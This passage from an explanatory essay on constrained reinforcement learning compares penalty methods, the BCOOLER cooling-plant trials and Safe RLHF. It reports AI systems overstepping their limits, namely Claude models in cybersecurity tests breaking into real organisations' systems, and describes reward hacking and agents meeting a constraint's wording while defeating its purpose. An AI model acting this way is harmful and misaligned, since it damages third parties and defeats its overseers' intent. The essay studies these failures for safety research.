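| Fixed weight 100 | 314.93 | 0.20 | 118.50 |

MetaL halved D4PG's overshoot and reduced the return by less than 1 per cent, which is a good result for an algorithm that starts with no information about the right penalty weight. Heavier fixed penalties didn't reliably improve compliance. On the humanoid, a weight of 100 left an overshoot of 0.62, the same as with no penalty, and the agent didn't learn to walk, earning a return of 1.3 out of 1,000.

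A fixed weight of 1.0 scored slightly higher than MetaL on the walker (851 against 843) and the quadruped (837 against 828), but both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On cart-pole, the same weight scored only 163, against 657 for MetaL. MetaL's practical advantage is that it gave reasonable results on all four tasks without a search for the weight. Its results still depend on the initial learning rate for λ, which has to be chosen, but at its worst tested rate MetaL scored about as well as RC-D4PG at its best.

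The ranking depends on the factor of 1,000 in the score. Calian and colleagues chose it because the maximum return is also about 1,000, so that performance and compliance would count equally. Recalculating the score from the published averages shows that MetaL ranks first only when the factor is between about 26 and 3,350. Plain D4PG ranks first below that range, and the fixed weight of 1.0 ranks first above it until RC-D4PG overtakes it at about 12,900. An engineer who considered violations four times as important as Calian and colleagues did would therefore choose a different algorithm.

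Overshoot also varied widely between tasks, which the overall figure of 0.24 does not show. On the humanoid, MetaL earned a much higher return than RC-D4PG, 857 against 295, but its overshoot was about the same, at 0.47. The thresholds appear to be shares of time steps, and for the humanoid they average 0.378. Adding the overshoot to that average suggests that the robot's joints were outside their limits up to 85 per cent of the time.

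The per-task results also show that a task the paper calls "unsolvable" can have a policy that stays within the limit but performs the task badly. On cart-pole, the fixed weight of 1.0 had no overshoot at any threshold or safety coefficient, including 0.05, the value the paper uses as its unsolvable example. Calian and colleagues say that RC-D4PG "overfits" to the constraint in such cases. If the constraint is hard, though, the low-return policy is the correct one, and MetaL's is unacceptable. On the walker, RC-D4PG kept almost exactly to the limits with a return of 810, while MetaL exceeded them by 0.13 with a return of 976.

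### When balancing is acceptable

MetaL, like soft constraints in general, suits cases in which a violation is only a nuisance. Even then, the final λ does not measure the effect of a violation in money or energy, so the engineer should compare the final J_C with β and decide whether the gap is acceptable.

If an agent can't do its task within a limit that must hold, such as a robot's minimum distance from people, the engineers need to find out and change the task or the machine. Even when the limit is achievable, a learned penalty is a weak safeguard. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a learned penalty with a system that overrides the agent's action whenever it predicts a violation. The override prevented all hard violations by construction. With the learned penalty, the hard violation rate on a simulated quadrotor drone was 35 per cent for the best version saved during training and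 59 per cent for the final version.

Much of the later work on multipliers tries to make control steadier rather than to handle thresholds that can't be met. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the standard update reacts only to accumulated violations, which makes costs oscillate around the limit. They added terms for the current violation and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the idea with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *CSPO* (2026) adds an extra penalty while the agent is over the limit, scaled to how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy.

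*CSPO*'s theory assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin, which *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) calls a standard assumption for this family of methods. If no policy can meet the threshold, *CSPO*'s extra penalty never switches off, which is the opposite of what MetaL does.

A few recent papers do address wrong or impossible thresholds. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, treat the threshold as unknown and have the agent estimate it from experience. They prove that total violations over T episodes grow roughly with √T, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. This helps when the true limit is a property of the environment that the agent can sample, such as a fluctuating capacity, but not when the threshold is a product manager's guess. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation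 learning* (2026) studies impossible constraints in agents that learn by copying demonstrations, and warns that learning the constraints from data may make impossible combinations more likely.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler remedy, a ceiling on λ. The researchers tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and set the ceiling at the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised return. In one task, steering a simulated car to a goal, no value met this threshold, so they used 0.3, which came closest. Like MetaL's slowdown, the ceiling stops λ from growing too large, and it also lets the designer state the acceptable loss of return in advance. However, it puts that return ahead of the constraint, so it is no more suitable than MetaL for a limit that the agent must never break.

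## What constraint satisfaction covers of AI safety

Every algorithm described so far requires someone to set a limit in advance. AI safety researchers also study harm that no stated limit describes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published three years before Dulac-Arnold's list of obstacles, set out five problems and has become a standard reference.

They define an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system caused unexpected harm, and they sort accidents by what went wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective, which leads to side effects or reward hacking. The designer may be able to recognise good behaviour but find it too expensive to check often (scalable oversight). Or the objective may be right, and the agent may still do damage while it is learning (safe exploration) or in conditions unlike its training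 (distributional shift). Their running example is an office cleaning robot:

| Problem | What the robot might do | Closest of the nine obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Safety constraints, if someone lists the vase |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess | Unspecified or competing rewards |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because nobody can check every item | None |
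| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Safety constraints |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office | Partly observable or changing systems |

Safe exploration is the only AI safety problem that closely matches the obstacle Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, defines it as respecting safety constraints during normal operation and during the initial learning period, which is almost exactly what they ask for. The gridworlds treat side effects, reward gaming and distributional shift as separate problems.

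Dulac-Arnold's papers discuss several of the other problems under other headings. Changing systems and explainability each have their own entry. The papers include explainability partly because a policy may find an unexpected way to control a system, and its operators will want to know what it is doing. Rare catastrophes come under reward functions, where Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend measuring worst-case as well as average performance. Their later paper puts societal challenges out of scope but encourages researchers to think about them.

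### Rewards that leave something out

These papers come closest to the alignment problem, the problem of getting an agent to do what its users intend, in their entry on reward functions. Product owners often don't have a clear idea of what they want to optimise, and they discover other metrics that matter after an agent has trained on one. Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors cite *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) among the possible remedies.

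This method treats the reward that the designer wrote, r̃, as evidence about the reward the designer really wants, r*. It assumes that the designer chose r̃ because it produces good behaviour in the environment M̃ that they had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate:

P(r* | r̃, M̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r*, M̃) · P(r*)

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a yard with paving and grass, and writes a reward that favours paving. The yard has no ice, so the designer would have written the same reward whether ice was harmless or disastrous. The candidates for the true reward therefore agree about grass but disagree widely about ice. A robot that plans to avoid states where the candidates disagree will go round the ice, even though nobody mentioned it. A CMDP with no cost for ice would let the robot drive across it.

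*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking in its experiments, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says it avoids side effects "to some degree". However, the robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless. The underlying problem also remains, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly.

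### The argument for separate constraints

Amodei himself later backed constraints as a tool for safe exploration. In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments for agents that must respect safety constraints while they train. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for the field.

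They argue that engineers already think about safety this way, by identifying hazards and keeping a system away from them. Safety requirements also tend to have a point beyond which further improvement has no practical use, which a threshold can express but a penalty weight can't. A fixed weight also takes trial and error to find, and it doesn't ensure safe behaviour during training, even if the final policy is safe.

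Ray and colleagues also address the objection that constraints merely move the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that any technique for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too, and they conjecture that costs will transfer better between tasks. For example, a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

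This is a good argument for keeping the two functions separate, but the paper's experiments don't test it, because the researchers wrote all the costs by hand. The experiments show how much reward an agent may lose by complying with its constraints. Across 18 environments, adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, a standard algorithm, removed about 97 per cent of its excess cost but also 76 per cent of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam had co-invented, kept 78 per cent of PPO's return but left 59 per cent of its excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks its constraints below every agent that satisfies them. By that rule, MetaL's high returns would not make up for its overshoot.

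Safety Gym also shows that an agent's measured safety depends on which events are assigned a cost. In the 2016 paper, the vase represents the things a designer forgets to protect. Safety Gym has vases too, and the simulator can assign a cost to touching one. However, one group of environments includes a vase but assigns no cost to hitting it, so an agent could knock it over in every episode and still have a perfect safety record.

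### Constraints in working cooling plants

Cosmin Paduraru, Jerry Li and Daniel Mankowitz, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later used constraints on real equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes live trials on two chiller plants with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. One plant cooled part of a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

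Their agent, BCOOLER, chose settings for the plant every five minutes, and its reward was the negative of the energy used. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The action constraints held by construction, because the agent considered only settings that met them. The constraints on readings needed a prediction. At each time step the agent generated up to 100,000 permitted actions, and a group of neural networks estimated how each would affect energy use and every constrained reading. For a reading with an upper limit u, the agent discarded an action if:

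μ + ασ > u

μ is the average prediction, σ is a measure of how much the networks disagree, and α sets how cautious to be. Suppose the limit is 10 degrees, the average prediction is 9.5 and σ is 0.4. With α = 1 the total is 9.9 and the action stays in. With α = 2 it is 10.3 and the agent discards the action. From what was left, the agent usually chose the action with the best energy estimate, allowing for uncertainty, and occasionally explored. If no safe action remained, it handed control back to the plant's existing rule-based controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

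This differs from a limit on average cost. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) distinguish three levels of safety. At the highest level, the system satisfies the constraint at every time step. At the middle level, it does so with at least a stated probability, and at the lowest, the method only encourages compliance. They place penalties and the usual CMDP limit on expected total cost at the lowest level. BCOOLER's action constraints belong at the highest. Its constraints on readings don't fit any level exactly, because the filter applies at every step but there is no stated probability that the constraints will hold. Luo and colleagues had found it very hard to get penalty values for soft constraints from the people they worked with, and impossible to guarantee hard constraints on future readings. The trials are therefore better evidence for explicit constraints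 in general than for the CMDP.

Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the existing controller running on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and found that BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use site. BCOOLER satisfied its constraints on readings most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. These are strong results for a system that learned without an accurate simulator, although they come from only two sites. The trials were also too short to show how much each safeguard contributed.

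Writing the constraints took a lot of work. The facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Some combinations of rules left the agent with no permitted action, and others forbade actions that the old controller took routinely. Engineers could find and relax these constraints because each one blocked an action that somebody expected, but a missing constraint may go unnoticed until harm occurs.

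### What a stated constraint can miss

Amodei and colleagues accept that engineers can often program an agent to avoid specific catastrophes, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible failure of an agent running a power grid.

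Learning the costs from people is promising, since the cooling managers found it easier to recognise a violation than to define one. But people can judge only the situations they see, and dangerous ones are rare in the logs. Another option is to give the agent a general budget for changing its surroundings, which would cover the vase without naming it, but "change" is hard to define. If the cost is the distance from the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but a robot that does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

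Even a well-chosen constraint needs a measurement that detects the harm. In the cooling data, Luo and colleagues found drifting sensors, sensors stuck on one value, and readings in different units from the numbers in the constraints. A limit of 50 degrees Fahrenheit offers little protection if the sensor reports Celsius. Engineers can check for such faults, as this team did. They can also limit the commands themselves wherever possible, since a cap on a setting doesn't rely on a prediction. But many harms, such as a recommender system upsetting someone, aren't controlled by any single setting.

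A policy can also stop meeting its constraints when the system changes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues altered properties such as pole length and joint damping after training D4PG, and in many cases the policy failed completely at its task. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) points out that wear and badly calibrated sensors can affect constraint satisfaction as well as reward. It presents an algorithm to reduce the problem and tests it on simulated tasks from the real-world RL suite.

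Robust methods typically plan for the worst case within a set P of possible dynamics. Applied to a cost, this gives:

max over p in P of C_p(π) ≤ V

Suppose a policy would cause 4 violations per episode on a new machine, 8 on a worn one and 15 on a badly worn one. The average is 9, which meets a limit of 10, but the policy fails the robust constraint because its worst case is 15. This constraint protects only against changes that the designer included in P, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that robust policies tend to be too conservative. BCOOLER instead retrained every day on new data. Daily retraining suits gradual wear, but after a sudden change the agent may break a limit before it has learned from the new conditions.

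The hardest problem arises when an agent satisfies the wording of a constraint but defeats its purpose. Suppose a video service limits the share of recommendations that its software labels as violent. If violent videos attract viewers, training will favour the ones that the software fails to label. The measured share stays below the limit while viewers see more violence. This can happen without the agent intending it.

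Human review can catch some of these cases. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old controller, which was practical because the agent had only 12 settings and engineers understood them all. Reviewers can check less when an agent has more actions and is better at finding unusual combinations of them. Constraint satisfaction is therefore most reliable as a safety method for narrow systems, the kind Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mostly had in mind.

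### Language models and agents

Researchers have since applied constraints to much more general systems. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback has received attention as a way to fine-tune large language models. In the usual version, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction serves as the reward.

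Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, added a constraint on harm to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. One model was trained on the helpfulness judgements to predict a reward, another was trained on the harmlessness judgements to predict a cost, and a Lagrange multiplier balanced the two during training. This is close to what Ray and colleagues had proposed, and nobody has to define harm in a formula. The method still depends on the cost model being accurate for answers unlike those that people judged. Like other CMDP limits, the constraint restricts only the average cost, so a few very harmful answers can still go through.

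A language model working as an agent can act on other computers as well as write text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company's first search of its records had missed a fourth case, but a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

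In its September 2026 assessment of all four cases, Anthropic explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released versions, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently.

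Whether a predefined constraint would have prevented the break-ins depends on its wording and enforcement. "Do not break into real systems" might have had little effect on a model that had been told it was in a simulation and believed it. A separate program on the network could have blocked contact with any address outside an approved list, whatever the model believed. BCOOLER's constraints on actions similarly hold without any judgement by the agent. But the test environment was already supposed to be cut off from the internet, so the block would have helped only if the same configuration mistake had not disabled it too.

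The case also resembles the problem that inverse reward design addresses. Anthropic wrote its instructions for a simulation, much as the designer of the delivery robot wrote a reward for a yard without ice. On the open internet, those instructions no longer reliably reflected what Anthropic wanted. An agent that allowed for the possibility that its instructions didn't fit its environment would have a reason to stop and ask whenever a system might be real.
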